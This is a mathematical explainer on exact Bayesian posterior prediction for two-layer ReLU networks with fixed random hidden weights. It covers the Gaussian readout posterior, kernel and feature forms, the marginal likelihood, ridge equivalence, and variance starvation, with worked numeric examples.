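# Exact Bayesian prediction in random-feature and two-layer ReLU networks

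## Two-layer ReLU networks, random features and Bayesian prediction

A two-layer ReLU network computes several weighted sums of the input, replaces the negative sums with zero, and combines the results with a second set of weights. Bayesian prediction gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on the training data and averages the predictions using these probabilities, so each prediction comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Most neural networks have no exact formula for this average, but a two-layer network does if its first set of weights is known and only the second is uncertain. The problem then reduces to linear regression, and the prediction is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose mean and variance can be computed exactly with matrix algebra.

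### The network

The input x is a list of d numbers. The network has p hidden units, and unit j has its own list of d hidden weights, θ_j. The unit computes the weighted sum θ_j·x and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. This operation, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network then adds up the units' outputs, each multiplied by a readout weight w_j:

f(x) = Σ_j w_j max(0, θ_j·x)

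The p outputs of the hidden units form the feature vector φ(x), so the same equation can be written as f(x) = w·φ(x). Many authors also add a constant, the bias, inside each unit, which shifts the point where the unit switches on.

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), with readout weights 2 and −3. When x is negative, both units are off and the output is zero. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and the output has slope 2. Above 1, both are on, and the output has slope 2 − 3 = −1. At x = 2, the feature vector is (2, 1) and the output is 2·2 − 3·1 = 1.

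The hidden weights and biases set where the function bends, and the readout weights set how sharply. At any given x, the output is linear in the readout weights, so doubling both of them doubles it, but it is not linear in the hidden weights and biases. As the second bend moves from 1 towards 2, the output at x = 1.25 rises from 1.75 to 2.5, then stays constant once the bend has passed 1.25. Most of the difficulty of Bayesian inference in these networks comes from this nonlinearity, and most of the weights are hidden weights. With d inputs, p hidden units and no biases, the network has p(d + 1) weights, of which only p are readout weights. For 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, that is 100 out of 10,100.

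### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

Suppose there are n training inputs x_i with observed outputs y_i, where each y_i equals f(x_i) plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance γ². The likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs given the weights. It is proportional to exp(−Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² / 2γ²), so weights that give a smaller squared error have a higher likelihood.

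The prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The readout weights are usually given independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance s². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by a constant so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data. The constant is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training outputs averaged over the prior. MacKay called it the evidence in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) and used it to compare models.

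To predict the output y* at a new input x*, one averages over the posterior:

p(y* | x*, data) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w, Θ) p(w, Θ | data) dw dΘ

Here Θ stands for all the hidden weights together. The distribution on the left is the posterior predictive.

Ordinary training picks one setting of the weights, often the one that maximises the posterior, instead of integrating over them. With fixed hidden weights and a Gaussian prior on the readout, the posterior maximum is the ridge regression solution, which minimises the squared error plus γ²/s² times the sum of the squared readout weights.

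If every training input to the two-unit network lies below 1, unit 2 outputs zero at every training point, so w_2 has no effect on the fit. The best single setting of the weights therefore has w_2 = 0, where the prior peaks, and its prediction at x = 3 extends the slope found below 1. The posterior for w_2 is the same as its prior. Unit 2 outputs 2 at x = 3, so uncertainty about w_2 adds 2²s² = 4s² to the variance of the Bayesian prediction there. The best single setting gives the same central prediction but omits this variance.

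If the hidden weights are uncertain as well, averaging over them can also shift the centre of the prediction. For example, two networks may fit the data about equally well with bends in different places. Their average has both bends, each at half strength, a function neither network could have produced.

Another argument for averaging over the posterior is accuracy. In the seminar talk *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) argues that real functions are seldom sums of three or so hidden units, so a sensible model has many, but that choosing the weights of a large network by maximum likelihood leads to drastic overfitting. He says that averaging should avoid this whatever the amount of data, provided that the model and prior are set up well and the computation is feasible.

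### Observation noise and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction is uncertain because of observation noise and epistemic uncertainty. Outputs scatter around f with variance γ², so even someone who knew f exactly could not predict the next y exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the noise as irreducible given the observation model and epistemic uncertainty as something that more data can in principle reduce. Whether more data reduce it depends on where the data lie. In the two-unit example, a handful of points above 1 would shrink the 4s² at x = 3, but a million more below 1 would leave it unchanged.

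MacKay warned readers not to confuse error bars on the fitted curve with the typical scatter of data points around it. For fixed features, the predictive variance is the sum of the readout variance, which determines the error bars, and the noise variance γ², which determines the scatter.

The split depends on the model, however. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention and point out that the same variability may count as noise under one model and as epistemic under another. For example, a network with two units cannot reproduce a third bend in the true function, so the misfit looks like noise, although a network with more units could learn the bend.

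Every variance derived from Bayes' rule is conditional on the model being correct. MacKay demonstrates this by fitting a noisy data set with 60 fixed bump-shaped functions. The error bars widen where data are sparse, as they should, but not beside one point that lies well off the curve. The model gives sharp jumps a very low probability, and the calculation assumes the model is correct, so it treats the point as an improbable outlier.

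### Three ways to treat the hidden weights

The joint posterior over both sets of weights factorises:

p(w, Θ | data) = p(w | Θ, data) · p(Θ | data)

For any Θ, the factor p(w | Θ, data) is exactly Gaussian, because the output is linear in w and both the prior and the noise are Gaussian. The only difficult factor is p(Θ | data), the posterior of the hidden weights. Researchers handle it in three ways.

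The simplest approach is to draw Θ once at random and never update it. The hidden units' outputs are then random features, and the readout is a Bayesian linear regression on them. The posterior predictive is a single Gaussian that can be computed exactly. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes uncertainty estimation for linear models in general as relatively easy and possible in exact ways. However, the prediction is exact only conditional on Θ. Its variance does not include uncertainty about Θ, and a different random draw gives a different Gaussian. Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee (2023), in *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression*, concede that conditioning on Θ can be unnatural in some settings and is "mainly for the convenience of analysis".

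One can instead draw many candidates for Θ and average over them. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, put a prior on a finite list of J candidates. Each candidate gives a Gaussian prediction, and the posterior predictive is a mixture of these J Gaussians. A candidate's weight in the mixture is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the training outputs under that candidate after averaging over the readout weights. In their experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, they used 200,000 candidates. The mixture is exact for the finite list but only approximates the posterior predictive under a continuous prior over Θ. Fisher and Marzouk say that no finite set of draws can fully explore the continuous space, and they find that the number of draws needed to cover it probably grows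 with n.

The remaining option is to infer Θ jointly with w under a continuous prior, which is what most people mean by a Bayesian neural network. The full posterior has no usable closed form, and Gillis and Trappenberg call it intractable for all but the simplest networks. People approximate it by fitting a Gaussian around one good setting of the weights, by fitting some other simple distribution (variational inference), or by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through weight space that visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Neal expects the two fitted approximations to capture the true posterior poorly. Markov chain Monte Carlo is exact only in the limit of long runs.

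So the exact answers exist where the hidden weights are known or come from a finite list. Fixing the hidden weights at one draw takes less computation than using the full posterior and may approximate it decently in particular cases. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, though, because a fixed draw leaves out the factor p(Θ | data).

### Where the ideas came from

The Bayesian work dates from the early 1990s, when MacKay studied models with fixed basis functions, which are equivalent to the known-Θ case. He noted that their Gaussian posterior is exact for any number of data points, and credited the framework to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. A companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992), treats networks whose hidden weights also adapt. It obtains error bars on the weights and the output from a Gaussian approximation around a trained network.

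Radford Neal of the University of Toronto instead sampled the posterior. His doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, which Springer published in revised form in 1996, used a Monte Carlo method that follows the gradient of the posterior and reported good results from large networks on small data sets. It also showed that when a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors grows infinitely wide, its prior becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

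Rahimi and Recht introduced random features in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) to speed up kernel machines, not to model uncertainty. Kernel machines use the data only through a kernel, a function k(x, x') that measures the similarity of two inputs, and the computation they need grows steeply with the size of the training set. Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with an explicit random feature map whose inner products φ(x)·φ(x') approximate it, and then fitted a ridge regression on the features. On a forest-cover data set with 522,000 examples, one version of the method reached a 2.2% test error in 25 minutes, while an exact kernel machine took 44 hours to reach the same error. The choice of features mattered a good deal, since another version had an error of 11.6% on the same data.

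Their features were random cosine waves and random grids rather than ReLU units, but the model still has the structure of a two-layer network with random hidden weights and a trained readout. The kernel can also be read as a prior covariance. If the readout weights are independent with variance s², the prior covariance of f(x) and f(x') is s² φ(x)·φ(x'). Ridge regression returns the most probable readout weights under a Gaussian prior, so the random-features predictor is the mean of a Bayesian prediction. Baek and colleagues start from this equivalence and study the predictive variance.

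### Notation

Authors use different letters and scalings for the same quantities. The symbol φ is especially easy to misread because Baek and colleagues use it for the inverse of the noise variance, not for the features. The left-hand column gives one consistent set of symbols, alongside the equivalents from three of the works above.

| Symbol and meaning | Baek and colleagues | Fisher and Marzouk | MacKay |
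|---|---|---|---|
| n, training points | n | n | N |
| d, input dimensions | d | d | 1 |
| p, hidden units | N | p | k |
| Θ, hidden weights | Θ | Θ | none (fixed functions) |
| w, readout weights | a | w | w |
| Φ, feature matrix (n rows, p columns; row i is φ(x_i)) | √d · Z | transpose of X_L | not used |
| γ², noise variance | 1/φ | γ² | 1/β |
| s², readout prior variance | dγ²/(npλ), with λ their ridge penalty | 1/p | 1/α |

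The choice s² = 1/p keeps the prior variance of the output, s² φ(x)·φ(x), from growing with the number of hidden units p. With a constant s², it would grow in proportion to p.

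## The exact prediction formula for a readout over fixed features

Once Θ is fixed, every feature vector φ(x_i) is a list of known numbers, and the p readout weights are the only unknowns. Stacking the training outputs into a column y and the feature vectors into the rows of Φ turns the model into

y = Φw + ε

where ε holds n independent Gaussian noise terms of variance γ². This is linear regression with the features as inputs. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, point out that the usual regression equations survive a nonlinear transformation φ of the inputs, because they need only an output that is linear in the weights.

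### The posterior of the readout weights

Bayes' rule multiplies the Gaussian prior on w by the likelihood. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(w | y, Θ) = −‖y − Φw‖²/(2γ²) − ‖w‖²/(2s²) + constant

Expanding the first square produces a term in yᵀy, which does not contain w and so joins the constant. What remains is

−½ wᵀAw + wᵀΦᵀy/γ² + constant, with A = ΦᵀΦ/γ² + I/s²

The p × p matrix A is always invertible, even with more features than data points, because the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ/γ² are nonnegative and adding I/s² increases each of them by 1/s².

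The next step is to complete the square. The expression −½(w − m)ᵀA(w − m) expands to −½wᵀAw + wᵀAm plus a constant, which matches the line above if Am = Φᵀy/γ². So the log posterior is a quadratic with its peak at m, and a density whose logarithm is a downward-curving quadratic is Gaussian:

w | y, Θ ~ N(m, A⁻¹), with m = A⁻¹Φᵀy/γ²

Here N(m, A⁻¹) means a Gaussian with mean m and covariance A⁻¹.

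A is the precision matrix of the posterior, the inverse of its covariance. The prior contributes I/s², and each training point x_i contributes φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ/γ². A new point therefore never reduces precision, and it adds precision only in the direction of its own feature vector. Processing the data one point at a time, using each posterior as the next prior, gives the same result as using all the data at once.

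### The prediction

The network's output at a new input x is φ(x)ᵀw, a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is φ(x)ᵀm and its variance is φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x). A new observation y* also carries its own noise, which adds γ²:

y* | x, data, Θ ~ N( φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹Φᵀy/γ², φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x) + γ² )

This is the posterior predictive for fixed features. The first part of the variance is the readout variance and the second is the noise variance.

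### A two-unit example

As an example, consider a network with one input and two hidden units without biases, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The first readout weight sets the slope for positive inputs, and the second sets how fast the function rises as x becomes more negative. The training points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), with s² = 1 and γ² = 0.25.

Both training inputs are positive, so the second unit is off at both. The feature vectors are (1, 0) and (2, 0), which gives

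- ΦᵀΦ = diag(5, 0), since 1² + 2² = 5
- A = diag(5/0.25 + 1, 0 + 1) = diag(21, 1)
- Φᵀy = (1·1 + 2·2, 0) = (5, 0)
- m = (5/(0.25·21), 0) = (20/21, 0) ≈ (0.952, 0)

The posterior variances of the two weights are 1/21 and 1. The predictions follow by inserting φ(x):

| Input x | φ(x) | Mean | Readout variance | Variance of a new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.298 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 2.857 | 0.429 | 0.679 |
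| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −3 | (0, 3) | 0 | 9 | 9.25 |

The two points lie on the line y = x, but the mean at x = 3 is 2.857 because the prior pulls the slope slightly towards zero. At x = −3 only the second unit is on. The data contain no information about its weight, so the readout variance there is the prior variance, 3²·1 = 9. At x = 0 both units output zero because they have no biases, so f(0) = 0 for every w and the readout variance is zero, as it would be without any data. Other features behave differently away from the data, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes how a limited set of features can lead to systematic underestimates of the uncertainty there.

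### The kernel form

The same prediction has a second form that works with an n-by-n matrix instead of a p-by-p one. Write K = s²ΦΦᵀ for the prior covariance of the network's outputs at the training inputs, and k(x) = s²Φφ(x) for the column of prior covariances between f(x) and those outputs. In this notation,

- mean = k(x)ᵀ(K + γ²I)⁻¹y
- readout variance = s²φ(x)ᵀφ(x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + γ²I)⁻¹k(x)

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the standard textbook on the subject, prove the equivalence in the chapter *Regression*. For the mean, multiply A by s²Φᵀ:

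A·s²Φᵀ = s²ΦᵀΦΦᵀ/γ² + Φᵀ = Φᵀ(K + γ²I)/γ²

Multiplying from the left by A⁻¹ and from the right by (K + γ²I)⁻¹ gives

s²Φᵀ(K + γ²I)⁻¹ = A⁻¹Φᵀ/γ²

Multiplying both sides by φ(x)ᵀ on the left and y on the right gives the kernel form of the mean on the left-hand side and the feature form on the right-hand side.

The variance uses the matrix inversion identity, which in this case takes two lines. Multiplying the definition of A by s²A⁻¹ gives s²I = s²A⁻¹ΦᵀΦ/γ² + A⁻¹. Replacing A⁻¹Φᵀ/γ² by the expression just found and rearranging gives

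A⁻¹ = s²I − s⁴Φᵀ(K + γ²I)⁻¹Φ

With φ(x) on both sides, this is the readout variance in kernel form. The first term is the prior variance of f(x), and the second is the reduction due to the data, which is never negative.

In the two-unit example, K has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Adding 0.25 to the diagonal gives a matrix with determinant 1.25·4.25 − 2·2 = 1.3125, and (K + γ²I)⁻¹y is (4/21, 8/21). At x = 3, k(x) = (3, 6), so the mean is 3·4/21 + 6·8/21 = 60/21 ≈ 2.857. The data reduce the variance there from 9 to 9 − 8.571 = 0.429. At x = −3, k(x) = (0, 0), so the mean is 0 and the variance stays at 9. At x = 0, the prior variance is zero.

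Helias and colleagues derive the kernel form more briefly, without computing the posterior of w. Under the prior, the training outputs and the new output are jointly Gaussian because they are all linear in the same Gaussian weights. Conditioning this joint distribution on the observed y, using the standard Gaussian formula, gives the predictive mean and variance.

### Which form is cheaper

The usual way to solve either system is a Cholesky factorisation, which splits the matrix into a triangular matrix times its transpose. For an n-by-n matrix this takes about n³/6 operations, and computing the variance at each new test input then takes on the order of n² more. The feature form has the same operation counts with p in place of n, so it needs fewer operations when p is smaller than n, and the kernel form needs fewer when n is smaller than p.

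Forming ΦᵀΦ also takes on the order of np² operations, which exceeds p³ whenever n is larger than p, and forming K from explicit features takes on the order of n²p. A robot-arm torque example in *Regression* has 44,484 training points. The kernel form would need about 15 trillion operations for the factorisation alone, and the book instead reports results from an approximation of size 4,096. With 1,000 features, the feature form would need about 45 billion operations, nearly all of them for ΦᵀΦ. With 100 data points and 10,000 features, the kernel form needs fewer operations.

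The kernel form also lets us predict without listing the features if we can compute the products s²φ(x)·φ(x') directly, because the features enter only through these products. The number of features p can then even be infinite.

The feature form compresses the data into ΦᵀΦ and Φᵀy, which together determine every prediction and do not grow in size with n. *Federated Bayesian Optimization via Thompson Sampling* (Dai, Low and Jaillet, 2020) uses this to share information between devices without sending raw data. Each device fits the Bayesian regression on the same random features, draws one w from its posterior and sends only those p numbers. An exact Gaussian process has no such vector to send, because its only parameters are the data points.

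### Several inputs at once

Predictions at different inputs share the same uncertain weights, so their errors are correlated. For m new inputs, collect the feature vectors in the rows of a matrix Φ*. The new outputs are jointly Gaussian with

- mean Φ*A⁻¹Φᵀy/γ²
- covariance Φ*A⁻¹Φ*ᵀ + γ²I

The diagonal entries of this covariance are the predictive variances at each input. The off-diagonal entries also affect the distribution of a difference, sum or maximum of several predictions.

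In the example, f(3) and f(6) both depend only on the first weight, so their correlation is exactly 1. Their readout variances are 0.429 and 1.714. Treating them as independent would give f(6) − f(3) a variance of 2.143, but the difference is three times the first weight, so its posterior variance is 9/21 = 0.429. The correlation between f(3) and f(−3) is zero because they depend on different weights and the data introduce no correlation between those weights.

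To sample a function from the posterior, we draw a single w from N(m, A⁻¹) and compute φ(x)ᵀw at every input of interest. Using the same w for all inputs gives the function values the correct correlations.

### The marginal likelihood

Before any data arrive, y = Φw + ε is a sum of two independent Gaussian terms, the first with covariance K and the second with covariance γ²I. So y is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K + γ²I, and the logarithm of its density at the observed outputs is the log marginal likelihood:

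log p(y | Θ) = −½ yᵀ(K + γ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + γ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures how well y fits the covariance that the features imply. The second penalizes flexibility, because features that allow a wide range of outputs give a covariance with a large determinant and spread probability over more possible outputs. The third depends only on n.

For the two-unit example, yᵀ(K + γ²I)⁻¹y = 1·4/21 + 2·8/21 = 0.952. The three terms are −0.476, −0.136 and −1.838, which sum to −2.450.

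We can check the log marginal likelihood by predicting the points in turn. Before any data, the output at x = 1 has mean 0 and variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the log density of the observed value 1 is −1.431. Given this point, the first weight has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2, so the output at x = 2 has mean 1.6 and variance 4·0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05. The log density of the observed value 2 is −1.020, and the two log densities sum to −2.450, with rounding. The marginal likelihood is thus the product of each point's predictive density given the earlier points, which is why it can be used to compare different draws of the hidden weights.

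The feature form has its own version, which is cheaper when p is smaller than n:

- det(K + γ²I) = γ²ⁿ s²ᵖ det A
- yᵀ(K + γ²I)⁻¹y = ‖y − Φm‖²/γ² + ‖m‖²/s²

In the example, the first line gives 0.25²·1·21 = 1.3125, as before. The second line splits the fit term into the squared misfit of the best weights and the size of those weights, each divided by its own variance.

### The mean is ridge regression

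Multiplying the log posterior of w by −2γ² turns its maximisation into the minimisation of

‖y − Φw‖² + (γ²/s²)‖w‖²

This is the ridge objective with penalty γ²/s². A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the ridge solution is the mean m. In the example, the penalty is 0.25 and the ridge slope is 5/(5 + 0.25) = 0.952. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the ordinary least-squares solution or, if many weight settings fit the data equally well, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

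The ridge fit does not determine the variance, because the mean depends on γ² and s² only through their ratio, while the variance also depends on their overall scale. In the example, multiplying both by four, to γ² = 1 and s² = 4, keeps the penalty at 0.25 and leaves every mean unchanged but makes every variance four times as large. The log marginal likelihood falls from −2.450 to −3.479, so the data carry some information about the overall scale that the ridge fit does not use.

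The equivalence between a ridge penalty λ and a prior on the weights requires a prior variance inversely proportional to λ, since a heavier penalty corresponds to a prior that holds the weights closer to zero. Baek and colleagues instead print a variance proportional to λ, and Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026) print the same expression in *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*.

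### The variance and the observed outputs

The outputs y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If γ² and s² are known, one can therefore compute every error bar from the inputs before measuring any outputs.

The readout variance does not reflect how badly the model fits the outputs. Suppose the outputs in the example were 2 and −1 instead of 1 and 2. No straight line through the origin fits these points, and Φᵀy = 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, so the mean prediction is zero everywhere. The readout variance at x = 3 is still 0.429. The bad fit shows up only in the log marginal likelihood, which falls from −2.450 to −11.974.

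The independence ends when γ² is estimated from the data. Baek and colleagues hold the ridge penalty fixed and choose the noise variance that maximises the marginal likelihood. With ŷ = Φm for the fitted training outputs, the result is

estimated γ² = yᵀ(y − ŷ)/n

This is the minimised ridge objective divided by n. Since the penalty is fixed, s² scales with γ², so the whole predictive variance is proportional to the estimate. In the example, outputs of 1 and 2 give an estimate of 0.119 and a readout variance of 0.204 at x = 3. Outputs of 2 and −1 give 2.5 and 4.286, both about 21 times as large. A poor fit now widens the error bars at every input, even far from the poorly fitted points.

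The accuracy of an estimated noise variance depends on the features. Baek and colleagues note that when there are more features than data points and the penalty goes to zero, the model reproduces the training outputs exactly and the estimate also goes to zero. In *Regression*, Gaussian process fits to one small data set with true noise standard deviation 0.1 gave estimates of 0.00005 when the assumed functions varied too quickly and 0.89 when they varied too slowly.

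Using a single estimate of γ² also ignores the uncertainty about it. If γ² has an inverse-gamma prior (a standard distribution for variances) and s² is a fixed multiple of γ², the integral over both unknowns can still be computed exactly. The prediction is then a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian and a width that depends on y.

### What the formula assumes

**Gaussian noise.** The derivation assumes independent Gaussian noise with the same variance γ² at every point. If the noise has known unequal variances or correlations, its covariance matrix replaces γ²I. Heavy-tailed noise is a problem because the predictive mean is a linear function of the outputs, so one large error can shift it substantially. At x = 3 in the example, the mean is (12y₁ + 24y₂)/21, and a recording error that added 10 to y₂ would move the prediction by 11.4. With γ² known, the error bar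 would not change.

Caprio and colleagues study how far such failures can distort the prediction. They suppose that the true likelihood is Gaussian with probability 1 − η and arbitrary with probability η, and they allow similar contamination of the prior. They then look for the smallest region that contains the new output with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution the contamination allows. In place of this region, they compute the ordinary Gaussian interval at the higher level (1 − α)/(1 − η). For a 90% interval and 5% contamination, the level is 94.7%, which at x = 3 widens the interval from 2.857 ± 1.36 to 2.857 ± 1.60. For a 95% interval and the same contamination, the level reaches 100% and the interval covers the whole line. They prove that the computed interval is no longer than the exact region, so even the wider interval may be too short. If labelled held-out data are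 available, they suggest choosing the smallest η at which the intervals cover the desired share of those data.

**A Gaussian prior.** The formula holds for any Gaussian prior on the readout, with the prior's inverse covariance in place of I/s². A non-Gaussian prior, such as a sharply peaked one that pushes most weights to zero, adds a term to the log posterior that is not quadratic in w, so completing the square no longer works.

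**Features chosen without looking at y.** The likelihood treats Φ as given and uses all the information in y to learn w. If y was also used to choose the features, the formula counts the same information twice. For example, suppose the outputs 2 and −1 from above are pure noise, and we build a single feature that equals 2 at the first input and −1 at the second. Its readout weight has posterior mean 0.952 and variance 1/21, the same as the slope when the data lay on a line, and the log marginal likelihood is again −2.450. The calculation gives a confident answer about a pattern that does not exist. Choosing features by looking only at the inputs x_i does not cause this problem. Random features satisfy the condition because they are drawn without using the data, but features from a trained network violate it because training uses y.

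### Classification

If the outputs are class labels, the Gaussian noise model does not make sense. The usual replacement passes f(x) through an S-shaped function to get the probability of label 1. In the probit model this function is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, written G here, and in the logistic model it is 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The logarithm of either function is not quadratic in w, so the posterior is not Gaussian.

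The difference already appears with a single feature that equals 1 at every training input, the prior w ~ N(0, 1), and a probit likelihood. After one observation with label 1, the posterior density is the prior density times 2G(w). This density is skewed to the right, with its peak at 0.506 and its mean at 0.564. After two observations, the posterior variance is 0.559 if both labels are 1 and 0.449 if the labels differ. The posterior variance therefore depends on the observed labels, even though the model has no noise variance to estimate.

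For the probit model, *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normal distributions* (2018) shows that a Gaussian prior still gives a posterior in a known family, the unified skew-normal, which consists of Gaussians reshaped by a cumulative Gaussian probability. *Bayesian conjugacy in probit, tobit, multinomial probit and extensions* (2022) extends the result to several classes and to censored outputs, where a measurement stops at some limit. The reshaping factor and the marginal likelihood are Gaussian probabilities in as many dimensions as there are data points, so they become hard to compute as n grows. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, call exact inference in the kernel version of the problem analytically intractable and compare two ways of replacing the posterior with a Gaussian.

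Fisher and Marzouk take a similar shortcut when they extend their network model to two classes. They replace the logistic function with a rescaled G and treat the posterior of the readout weights as Gaussian, using the mean μ and variance v from the regression formula. The probability of label 1 is then approximately

G( μ / √(8/π + v) )

With μ = 2, the formula gives 0.895 when v = 0 and 0.783 when v = 4, so uncertainty about the readout pulls the probability towards one half. Both steps behind the formula are approximations, and the Gaussian posterior is exact only for the regression problem it came from.

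## How the predicted uncertainty varies with the input

The readout variance at an input x is v(x) = φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x), where A is the posterior precision matrix of the readout weights. Ideally, this variance would be small near the training inputs and large far from them, but random ReLU features only partly behave this way.

### What one more data point does

Suppose we have a posterior and then observe the output at a further input x₀. Let c(x, x₀) = φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x₀) be the posterior covariance between f(x) and f(x₀). The value f(x) and the new output are jointly Gaussian, so the standard conditioning formula gives

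v_new(x) = v(x) − c(x, x₀)² / (γ² + v(x₀))

The subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so a new observation never increases the readout variance at any input. If f(x) and f(x₀) are uncorrelated, observing at x₀ leaves the variance at x unchanged. This holds for fixed γ² and s², but not if we re-estimate the noise variance after each observation.

If no training point activates unit j, its column in Φ is zero. Its row and column in A are then zero except for the prior term 1/s² on the diagonal, so its readout weight keeps the prior variance s² and is uncorrelated with the other weights. At any input x that activates the unit, it adds s²φ_j(x)² to the predicted variance, as the second unit did at x = −3 in the two-unit example.

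The variance is less sensible in gaps between clusters of data. In a network with one input and biases, if no unit switches on or off between the points a and b, every function the network can compute is a straight line from a to b. A fraction r of the way across, f equals (1 − r)f(a) + r f(b). The standard deviation of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the standard deviations, so the error bar inside the gap is never wider than the wider of the two at its ends, however large the gap is. The same holds in d dimensions along any line segment that crosses no unit's switching boundary.

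*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* reports a similar pattern on a synthetic regression task. Uncertainty estimates built on random two-layer ReLU networks collapsed between the training clusters, while estimates built on random cosine features grew with distance from the data. The random ReLU functions were close to linear across the domain. The experiment trained its networks by gradient descent instead of using the exact formula, so it is only indirect evidence for the argument above.

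### Variance starvation

If we keep the p features fixed and add data, the data eventually determine every readout weight. When the training inputs come from a fixed distribution, ΦᵀΦ is approximately nM, where M is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over that distribution. Once M has full rank and n is large, the prior term I/s² in A becomes negligible, and

v(x) ≈ (γ²/n) φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x)

The input x affects only the constant in front of 1/n, so the variance shrinks as 1/n everywhere, even where there are no data. Averaged over the training points, the readout variance is exactly (γ²/n)(p − tr(A⁻¹)/s²), which is always below γ²p/n.

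For example, suppose the two-unit network has 500 training points at x = 1 and 500 at x = −1, with s² = 1 and γ² = 0.25. The readout variance at x = 100 falls from 10,000 to about 5, although no training input is near 100.

This shrinkage is correct if the true function is a combination of these p features, because two slopes determine the whole function and 1,000 points are enough to estimate them very accurately. It is an error when the features approximate something richer, such as a Gaussian process with a kernel that decays with distance, whose variance should return to its prior level away from the data.

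Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017) named the problem variance starvation in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*. They approximated a one-dimensional Gaussian process with 1,000 random Fourier features, which are random cosine waves introduced by Rahimi and Recht. With 100 observations the confidence bounds were reasonable, but with 1,000 the variance was very small relative to the scale of the mean. They warn that the problem becomes serious when the number of data points is close to or above the number of features.

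A rough calculation explains why the loss sets in gradually. At an input far from the data, the phases of the cosine waves are nearly unrelated to their phases at the training points, so φ(x) behaves like a random vector. The exact process would have zero covariance between f(x) and the training outputs, but the finite features give small accidental covariances. On average these remove a fraction

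(1/p) Σ_i λ_i / (λ_i + γ²)

of the prior variance, where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the n-by-n kernel matrix K. Each term in the sum is below 1, so the fraction is at most n/p. In the experiment with 1,000 features, that is at most 10% for 100 points, while for 1,000 points the bound allows everything to go. How much actually goes depends on the eigenvalues. A smooth kernel on closely spaced points has few large ones and loses less.

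*Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) approximates a Gaussian process posterior with 2,000 Fourier features. With 4 observations, the approximation looks like the exact posterior. With 1,000 observations, variance starvation has begun and the predictions away from the data are visibly worse, even though there are twice as many features as observations.

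### Keeping the features for the prior only

Wilson and colleagues' remedy starts from Matheron's rule, which geostatisticians have used since the 1970s. It turns a draw from the prior into a draw from the posterior by adding a correction:

1. Draw a function g from the prior, and draw noise ε for the n training points.
2. Compute the residuals y − g(X) − ε, where g(X) lists the values of g at the training inputs.
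3. Add k(x)ᵀ(K + γ²I)⁻¹(y − g(X) − ε) to g(x).

If the covariances k(x) and K come from the random features, the result is an exact draw from the finite-feature posterior, including its variance starvation. Wilson and colleagues use the random features only to draw g, and use the true kernel in the correction. Both g and ε average to zero, so the mean of the draws is the exact Gaussian process mean. For a kernel that decays with distance, the correction vanishes far from the data and the draw returns to g, which has the full prior variance. Wilson and colleagues also prove that the covariance error introduced by the random features falls as the inverse square root of the number of features.

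The correction requires solving a system of n equations, which random features were meant to avoid. For large data sets, a smaller set of representative locations replaces the training points.

They compared the two methods, using the same total number of basis functions for each, by estimating the distance between the true posterior and 100,000 sampled functions at 1,024 test locations. Draws from the feature posterior became less accurate as the amount of data grew relative to the number of basis functions, and more so in higher dimensions. The corrected draws stayed accurate and sometimes improved. They also used the draws for Thompson sampling, an optimisation method that repeatedly draws a function from the posterior and evaluates the objective at that function's minimum. With too few features for the amount of data, the feature posterior often did worse than much simpler methods, while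 the corrected draws matched or beat the competing methods in every case they tried.

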